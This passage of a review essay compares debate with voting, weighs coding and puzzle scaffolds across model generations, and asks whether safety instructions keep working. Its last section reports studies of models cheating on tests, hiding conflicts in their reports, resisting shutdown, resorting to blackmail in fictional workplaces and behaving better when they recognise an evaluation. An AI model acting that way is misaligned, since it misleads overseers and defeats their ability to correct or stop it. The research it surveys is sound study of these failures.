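Debate with six answers scored 6.5 points higher than a single answer, while a vote over three answers scored 5.8 points higher. The three revised answers in the debate therefore added only 0.7 points, or about nine questions, whereas adding three more independent answers to the vote added 2.8 points, or about 37 questions. The difference between debate and voting could be due to chance at six answers but not at nine.

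Counting answers also understates the computation debate uses, because the copies have to read one another's answers. Suppose the question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 200. Both methods generate six answers, or 1,200 tokens. For the vote, the model reads the question six times, or 600 tokens. In the debate, each of the three copies reads the question for its first answer, then the question and all three first answers for its second. That comes to 300 + 3 × 700 = 2,400 tokens, four times as many as for the vote.

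Voting works best when the answers contain different errors. Du and colleagues describe the copies as "agreeable". Copies that read one another's answers tend to agree, perhaps because they were trained to follow instructions, and an error can then spread from one copy to the others.

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of debate with other strategies on seven datasets, using GPT-3.5. Debate did not reliably beat voting, and its results depended heavily on the settings. On MedQA, Du and colleagues' debate method scored 64% with its best settings, against 60% for voting and 65% for a simplified Medprompt. In another debate method, a second copy had to disagree with the first even when the first was right, which made the final answers worse than the first copy's initial ones. Adjusting how readily the copies agreed could make debate outperform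 every other strategy in the study, but settings that worked on one dataset often did worse on another.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. The tests used newer models, namely GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with about six calls per question. No debate method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o mini.

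| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 65.3% | 91.1% | 71.7% |
| Step by step | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote over step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Debate (Du and colleagues) | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

The paper says that this kind of debate did worse than a single step-by-step answer on all nine benchmarks, but in its results, debate did better on GSM8K and MATH. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the debating copies were not told to reason step by step. On MMLU, that instruction alone added 15 points. Three of the other debate methods did include step-by-step reasoning, but they didn't reliably beat a single answer either.

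Most later studies also favor voting over debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU. They did no better than a vote over nine answers, and on CommonsenseQA they did 2.3 points worse. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gave both methods the same number of tokens. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. Debate compared best with voting in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), where it was slightly ahead on average on open models.

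Debate therefore still beats a single answer on some newer models, but mostly because it generates several answers. A better form of debate may still exist. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on the usual design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

### Teams of agents on stronger models

On tasks with many steps, several agents can divide the work as well as compare answers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, keeping the total computing budget equal. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks for a single agent, a team of debating peers, and a team with a coordinator that assigns the work.

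| Task | One agent | Debating peers | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item takes only a few steps, each of which depends on the last, and the teams used their budget on messages about unnecessary subtasks. Across all teams and benchmarks, the average effect was a relative loss of 0.3%.

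Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark. If so, a team that helps today's models could stop helping better ones. But debating peers still helped on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold is also imprecise, because its calculation uses an estimated effect of team size that was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487). The pattern behind the threshold, that teams help less when a single agent does better, was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. A single agent can also do well because the task is easy, not only because the model is strong.

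Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) find in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* that the advantage of teams of agents shrinks as models improve. They point out that models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handle long contexts and tools better, which removes some of the original reasons for dividing the work. Microsoft's diagnostic panel also produced larger gains for weaker models.

### Checks that bring in new information

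A model that rereads its answer usually has only the information it used to write it, but running code can give it new information. Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of running tests and of written reflection separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and both together raised it to 68%. Each 8-point change is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. But without feedback from running code, AgentCoder and LDB also lost most or all of their gains on GPT-4o and o1-mini.

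AgentVerse, one of the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, also runs the programs it writes. Compared with a single step-by-step answer, it raised GPT-4o mini's score on HumanEval from 78.0% to 85.6% but lowered its score on MBPP from 62.3% to 58.9%. Running code has the best record of the checks in these studies, but it doesn't always raise scores.

Search engines and calculators can also supply missing information. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such tools made models better at correcting their answers, but the later retests of self-correction and debate described here didn't repeat that study. *AhaPro* cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is, which suggests that finding the error is a large part of the difficulty.

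Different models are trained differently, so they make partly different mistakes. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Zhang and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' debate method with a mixture of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Average accuracy over the nine benchmarks was 76.7%, compared with 74.3% when only copies of GPT-4o mini debated and 69.9% when only copies of Llama did.

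They present this as a gain over step-by-step prompting, but their baseline of 72.5% averages the two models. GPT-4o mini alone averaged 77.0% with a single step-by-step answer, using about a sixth as many calls. Kim and colleagues also tested mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of debating peers gained 2.0 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member.

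## Scaffolds for coding agents and interactive puzzles

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop with a computer, through a program called a scaffold. In each cycle, the scaffold sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of budget. The scaffold's designers choose which actions the model can take and how much of the record it can see. Newer coding models need less help with actions, but on some interactive puzzles, how much of the record the model sees still changes scores by 30 points or more.

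### SWE-agent's special commands

SWE-bench tests agents on 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent must change a project's code so that a set of tests passes. Early systems searched for relevant files once and then had a model write the whole change without running any code. The best of them solved 3.8% of the problems.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo in a loop. They noticed that it used the ordinary Linux command line badly. It wandered from folder to folder, its searches sometimes returned many irrelevant lines, and it had no simple way to change a few lines in the middle of a file. So they wrote new commands for it. The search commands return up to 50 results, or a message to narrow the search if there are more. Another command opens a file in a window of 100 numbered lines. To replace lines 404 to 407, the model writes "edit 404:407"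 and the new text. The scaffold rejects edits that would introduce syntax errors and otherwise shows the model the revised lines. To keep the history short, it also cuts all but the last five outputs to one line each.

The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One file search, no loop | 2.7% |
| Loop with the plain command line | 11.0% |
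| SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent without the edit command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent without the search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent with the full record | 15.0% |

The loop added 8.3 points and SWE-agent's interface another 7.0. Both gains are larger than chance would easily produce. Yang and colleagues also report a 10.7-point gain for the interface, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a worked demonstration in its prompt to a command-line agent without one. With no demonstration for either, SWE-agent scored 16.3% and the command-line agent 7.3%, a gain of 9.0 points. Yang and colleagues chose the design using separate development tasks, so it is unlikely that they just fitted it to the test.

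Most of the gain depended on the edit command, without which the rest of the interface did no better than the plain command line. The losses from removing the search commands or keeping the full record were small enough to be due to chance. A badly designed search command was worse than having none. When the scaffold showed matches one at a time, as editors for human programmers often do, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.0% of the tasks. It tended to look through every match, which could exhaust its budget.

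### The same group's 100-line agent

In 2025, the SWE-agent team released a much simpler version, mini-SWE-agent. Its core loop is about 100 lines long, and its only tool is the command line (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). It has no special commands for searching, viewing or editing. Its structure is close to that of the plain loop that had scored 11%.

With Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, this simple agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, according to the project description in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. Verified is a different subset, 500 tasks that people checked for faults, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the rise of about 60 points is far larger than the 7 points GPT-4 Turbo gained from SWE-agent's interface, so most of the rise must come from the newer model.

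With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on Verified in its developers' tests, while Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with its own unpublished scaffold. On 500 tasks, the 5-point difference between these unpaired scores could be due to chance. Anthropic's scaffold may have helped a little, but Sonnet 4 evidently needed no special editor to fix most of the bugs.

Developers now train models specifically to work as coding agents, which probably explains why the plain command line is enough. If so, training now provides the gain that once came from SWE-agent's commands. A direct test would run both scaffolds on GPT-4 Turbo and a series of later models, but the published scores don't provide that comparison.

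SWE-bench now uses the simple agent for its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model in the same minimal loop so that differences in score reflect the models.

### Commercial tools against METR's scaffolds

METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, before each action, one model call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals so that only the best one runs.

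Some readers suspected that the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds made models look weaker than they are, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this on two models from 2025, recalculating their time horizons on many random resamplings of the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the resamplings. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer time horizon than Triframe did in only 14.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

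The result doesn't quite show that simple scaffolds are enough. Codex is also a simple loop, with longer instructions and a better file editor, so on GPT-5 the commercial tool had the simpler structure. METR's preliminary runs also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which would mean that extra structure helps GPT-5 but not Opus 4.5.

The tests may also have been unfair to the commercial tools, which people mostly use interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The token budget may have been too small, but giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that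 may suit OpenAI's tool better.

The project page *mini-swe-agent* reports a similar outcome on a different coding test, DeepSWE, where its agent beat both Claude Code and Codex.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A larger set of comparisons gives specialized scaffolds more credit. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine tests. On a small sample of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 runs. On a test of reproducing published research, a scaffold written for that test won 9 of 12. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split as lopsided as 11 to 1 would turn up about once in 160 trials, and 9 to 3 about once in seven, so only the result for SWE-agent is convincing. (Even that treats the runs as independent, though some of them used the same model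 with different amounts of reasoning.)

SWE-agent beat a general scaffold that had to handle customer service and research as well as programming, and in which the model took every action by writing Python code. The result therefore doesn't show that SWE-agent's special commands still beat a plain command line, and it doesn't contradict the success of mini-SWE-agent. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, which may be reason enough to use it.

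Some of these differences come more from faults than from design. On three of the tests, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing software package in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Another scaffold, for airline customer service, had real test questions among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they searched the logs after paying for the runs, and they threw out the results.

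The leaderboard also shows that a good scaffold for one model can be a poor one for another. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed the leaderboard's data, which by then covered 18 models, and found more cases of this. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, switching to the specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The ranking of models also often changed with the scaffold. On a test of scientific data analysis, however, the specialized scaffold made models both cheaper and more accurate.

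In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with two years of progress in models, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year. They calculate that, after allowing for cost and for differences between tests, the choice of scaffold explains more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. That result depends on how much the models and scaffolds on the leaderboard vary, and a wider range of models could reverse it. The study also measures every effect against one general-purpose scaffold, and some of the specialized scaffolds may be overfitted to their tests.

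### Why set-up matters so much on ARC-AGI-3

The strongest evidence that scaffolds still matter for the newest models comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. In each of its simple two-dimensional games, the model receives a grid of colored cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with first-time human players.

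GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to the test's standard scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

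OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The ARC Prize Foundation replied that the standard set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since adopted both approaches, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one score with the standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and another with a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's own method of preserving context. The table also includes later scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

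| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Each column makes sense only alongside the other. In the last three rows, the adapter adds 30 to 48 points with the weights unchanged, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that nobody should compare scores across set-ups, but its headline gives the scaffold too much credit, because an adapter can't supply the ability to work out a game's rules.

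For GPT-6 Astra, the set-up mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across all six effort levels, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard scaffold. The adapter also made the test cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at the highest effort, because the model didn't have to repeat its earlier thinking.

ARC Prize tested the adapter only as a whole, so it isn't clear which of the two features produced most of the gain. The adapter added 61.5 points even with reasoning set to "none", when the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve. At that setting, the better handling of the game's history is the likelier cause.

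The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, just as it did for "Let's think step by step". The adapter contains no hints about the games. It restores retained reasoning, which OpenAI's models had throughout training and its customers already have in ChatGPT and Codex. Those customers would lose the 30 points on GPT-6.2 Astra if they used a cruder scaffold. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, but it may handicap a model more if its training relied on retained reasoning.

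SWE-agent had also shortened its record, apparently without harm, by removing old computer output while keeping the model's plans and actions. The standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 instead kept the moves and discarded the reasoning.

### How quickly later models caught up

On the ARC tests, too, newer models soon overtook some elaborate scaffolds. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test without interactive games, by running GPT-5.2 inside its own scaffold. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) puts this about 15 points above the previous best. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% the month after. By August, even Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, had 84.6%. The later scores may come from a different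 set of puzzles, but Poetiq's developers could study the public ones in advance, which if anything would favor the scaffold.

On ARC-AGI-3, a scaffold called Schema produced a much larger gain. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3% in the standard set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. They reran the lower-scoring games at a higher effort level and kept the better score, which inflates the result but can't account for most of the 82-point gain over the standard set-up.

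About six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored higher still with the provider adapter, which includes no instructions to model the game. It did much of this modeling unprompted. In its notes, it tracked objects and rules in a compact notation of its own, writing lines such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move. When the testers gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own tools, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving patrols. This is better evidence of absorption than two similar scores would be, because the newer model could be seen doing what the earlier scaffold had prescribed. But it still needs a set-up that preserves its context. In the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra still scores well below GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema, though on different games.

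Smaller models still seem to gain a lot. Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone (ARC Prize, 2026) with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. By December, Tufa Labs had won the full competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. In ARC Prize's list of model results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored at most 5.81%, and many others scored lower. Competitors may also retrain their models, so the difference isn't all due to scaffolding. On ARC-AGI-2, the competition's best score rose from 24% (ARC Prize, 2025) to 91.25% a year later.

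### Whether scaffolds will become redundant

People who expect scaffolds to become redundant can point to SWE-agent, Poetiq and Schema. In each case, a later model did about as well or better with a simpler set-up. Future models may also build whatever tools they need, as Gundlach and colleagues mention, and GPT-6 Astra's maze solver is an early example. On this view, a team may gain less from spending months on a scaffold than from waiting for the next model.

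Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now, mainly because a company can develop a model and a scaffold together. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, which outsiders can't do. Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on the test of reproducing research. This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, as the researchers acknowledge, and in its own tests METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5. Gundlach and colleagues' data also don't track scaffolds over time, so their forecast is based on judgment rather than a measured trend.

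OpenAI still develops scaffolds for its strongest models. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announces an update to the Codex scaffold along with the model, and reports that the two together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. A test of accuracy would not detect this gain in speed.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls interfaces like SWE-agent's "transitional mechanisms", needed because programmers designed most software for people. If they redesign software for machines to operate directly, these interfaces' special commands will disappear even if models don't improve.

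Much of the disagreement comes from treating all parts of a scaffold alike. A model can learn in training how to search a project, edit a file or test a theory about a game, so the parts that provided instructions for those skills have lost most of their value. The scaffold still has to supply information that training can't, such as what happened twenty moves ago in the current game or whether the program the model has just written passes its tests. Similarly, running the code remained useful when models corrected their own programs.

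Even on ARC-AGI-3, better models benefit less from the adapter. With the standard scaffold, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 70.3% in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 80%. Scores with the adapter are already at or near 100%, so its measured gain will keep shrinking as the standard scores rise, even if retained reasoning would still help on harder games. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

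## Instructions meant to make a model behave safely

Some prompts are meant to prevent misbehavior, such as discriminating against job applicants or cheating on a test. The gain from such a prompt is the drop in how often the model misbehaves.

To be useful in the long run, a safety instruction has to work on later models, and in real use as well as in a simplified test. Many studies check only one of these two conditions. A low rate of misbehavior in a later model is also hard to interpret because it has at least three possible explanations. The table shows what each one predicts.

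| Explanation | Test, no instruction | Test, with instruction | Real use, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction works better | High | Low | Low |
| Training removed the behavior | Low | Low | Low |
| The model recognizes the test | High or low | Low | High |

Testing the later model without the instruction separates the first two explanations. Ruling out the third is harder, because researchers rarely get to observe real use. A test may also give the behavior little chance to appear, as may have happened when researchers failed to replicate the finding that models give worse answers to uneducated users.

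### Discrimination in hiring and other decisions

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer. They varied only the person's age, race and gender. Their discrimination score is the difference between the log odds of a "yes" for a given person and for a 60-year-old white man. A score of 1 means that if the white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", the other person would have a 73% chance.

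Without any instruction, Claude's decisions favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and worked against people over 60. Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of this bias. The two most effective instructions were a warning that discrimination in either direction would have legal consequences and a request to decide as if the model had seen a profile without the protected characteristics. Each brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. Claude's decisions otherwise stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the old and new ones. But rewriting the questions in a different style changed the score about as much as switching between instructions did, an early sign that the result depended on the setting.

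*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested the legal warning and three other instructions on newer models that screened real résumés. The simple version of the task contained little besides the résumé. The realistic version added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the employer's careers page. The table shows how much more often each model recommended interviewing Black candidates than white candidates with the same résumé. These results come from prompts using only the warning from Tamkin and colleagues, with Meta as the employer in the realistic version.

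| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The first column seems to show that the instructions work on later models, and the second that they fail in a realistic setting. Both conclusions are uncertain because every condition included one of the four instructions. Without a warning, the newer models might still have shown little bias on the simple prompt, and the gap on the realistic one might have been even larger. The results do show that a near-zero score on the simple test didn't predict the score on the realistic one.

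The cause of the gap is unclear. Meta's page included language about diversity, but deleting it left the bias about the same size. Asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning first seemed to help. Karvonen and Marks say this eliminated the bias, but their results still show a gap of almost 4 points for GPT-4o, averaged over the four instructions. When the prompt also said that only about the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, Gemini's gap rose from almost nothing to 7 points. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

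Changing the model's internal activations worked better. Karvonen and Marks used the made-up decisions from the 2023 study to find the directions in those activations that correspond to race and gender, then neutralized those directions while the model ran. With the same legal warning in the prompt, this cut Gemma 3 12B's gap from 9.9 points to 1.8. It also lowered that model's MMLU score by 3.7 points, although two of the other three models lost less than half a point. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial models can't apply it.

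### Telling a model not to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in nearly every attempt at one research engineering task, and that changing the prompt made little difference. In an informal rerun of that task, o3 cheated in all ten attempts. Forbidding the specific shortcut had no effect, but warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three. In another informal test, o3 cheated or tried to cheat in 72% of chess games against a much stronger program, and in 12% when the prompt said "Please don't cheat." The effect of such instructions on o3 therefore depended on the task and the wording.

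Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the effect of wording more systematically. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. An honest solution can't pass such tests, so every pass counts as cheating. In the loosest prompt, they told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description.

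On single-function problems, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On larger tasks, where an agent edits several files in a real project, similar wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tested only single-function problems would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the wording reduces cheating in realistic work.

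Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human worked better on the large tasks. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on eight models. Six of the eight still sometimes cheated when given only a brief instruction not to. A stronger combined intervention ended the cheating in six.

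A test on models from 2026 suggests that clear wording still helps, at least on small problems. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the description. Their basic prompt resembled the loosest one in *ImpossibleBench*. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence stating that the description takes priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 attempts.

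For GPT-5.6, this is a drop of 86 points, close to the 91 points for GPT-5 a year earlier, so the gain seems to have lasted. For the two Claude models there was no gain to measure, because they behaved well without the sentence. That fits the idea that training removed the behavior, although they could also have recognized an obvious test. (With 40 attempts per model, a true cheating rate of up to about 7% could still produce no cases.)

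The added sentence may work by clarifying which of two conflicting demands takes priority, since the basic prompt also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. But confusion alone doesn't explain why three models cheated in the main experiment. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the conflict in 95% of attempts, yet their final reports clearly disclosed it in only 27%. A note that a human auditor would review every change had no clear effect.

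Asking the models about cheating would not have revealed the problem. Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas and asked what the model would do. When answering as themselves, the seven models chose the improper shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. GPT-5.6 never chose it, but it cheated in most of the coding tasks.

### Successive versions with and without the instruction

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, provide the best evidence on how an instruction's effect changes between model versions. They gave 22 models the same 23 computer security puzzles under three prompts. One had no rule about cheating, and another prohibited looking up solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. The strictest included a list of prohibited actions, a notice that the evaluation was monitored and a threat of automatic failure. The table shows the share of puzzles on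 which a model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded.

| Model | No rule | Prohibition | Prohibition with threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| Average of all models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

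The plain prohibition made no difference to Opus 4.6 but prevented most of Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat. The gain grew from 0 to 56.5 points across the three versions, too large a change to be chance even with 23 puzzles. The instruction itself had become more effective. Training had not removed the behavior, since the newest version tried to cheat more often than the other two when nothing forbade it.

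The pattern was different for the two GPT models. Even without a rule, GPT-5.5 cheated much less than GPT-5.4, so training may have reduced the tendency. GPT-5.5 also had less need to cheat, since it solved 17 puzzles honestly under the plain prohibition, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4.

"Cheat" is a little harsh for the agents given no rule, because they had a web search tool and nobody had told them not to look up solutions. Part of the gain therefore comes from telling the model the rules. The results with the threat are also hard to apply outside a test, because that prompt tells the model it is in a monitored evaluation. A low rate could mean only that the model avoids cheating when it expects to be caught.

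Instructions can also backfire. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 7 puzzles without a rule and on 16 with the plain prohibition. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that prohibitions shifted the remaining attempts from web searches towards probing the test's own files. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the strictest prompt. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that stricter rules reduced cheating in games by all five models but did not eliminate it.

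Low cheating rates on one test often don't carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only 0.6% of the time. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked models to rebuild whole programs, gave them internet access, and told them in the prompt that cheating wasn't allowed. A panel of language models still flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 21%.

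Newer models may also be better at finding opportunities to cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) planted clues that would let an agent take a shortcut. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than several 2026 models, and acted on fewer of those they found. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. Both results are evidence against a steady decline in cheating through training.

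### Shutdown and harmful acts in simulated workplaces

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that the computer would shut down. It counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. xAI's Grok 4 was the most extreme case. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Grok 4 avoided shutdown 67% of the time even after Palisade clarified that the model should allow the shutdown even if that meant not finishing its current task. When the prompt said that this instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction", the rate was 2%.

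Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown proceed, and the resistance disappeared. Unclear instructions therefore seem to have caused at least part of the original behavior, much like the cheating that stopped when Ozer and Nti said which requirement came first. These results all concern models from 2025, so they don't show whether later models need the clarification.

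Confusion is a less likely explanation for the results of Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025), which placed models in fictional companies. In one scenario, Claude could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Models from every major developer in the study were at least sometimes willing to do serious harm, such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Anthropic, as quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributed this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said it knew of no such cases in real use. Explicit prohibitions made the behavior less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

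The study also compared runs by whether Claude Opus 4 wrote that it was being tested. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. The two groups of runs could have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the better behavior.

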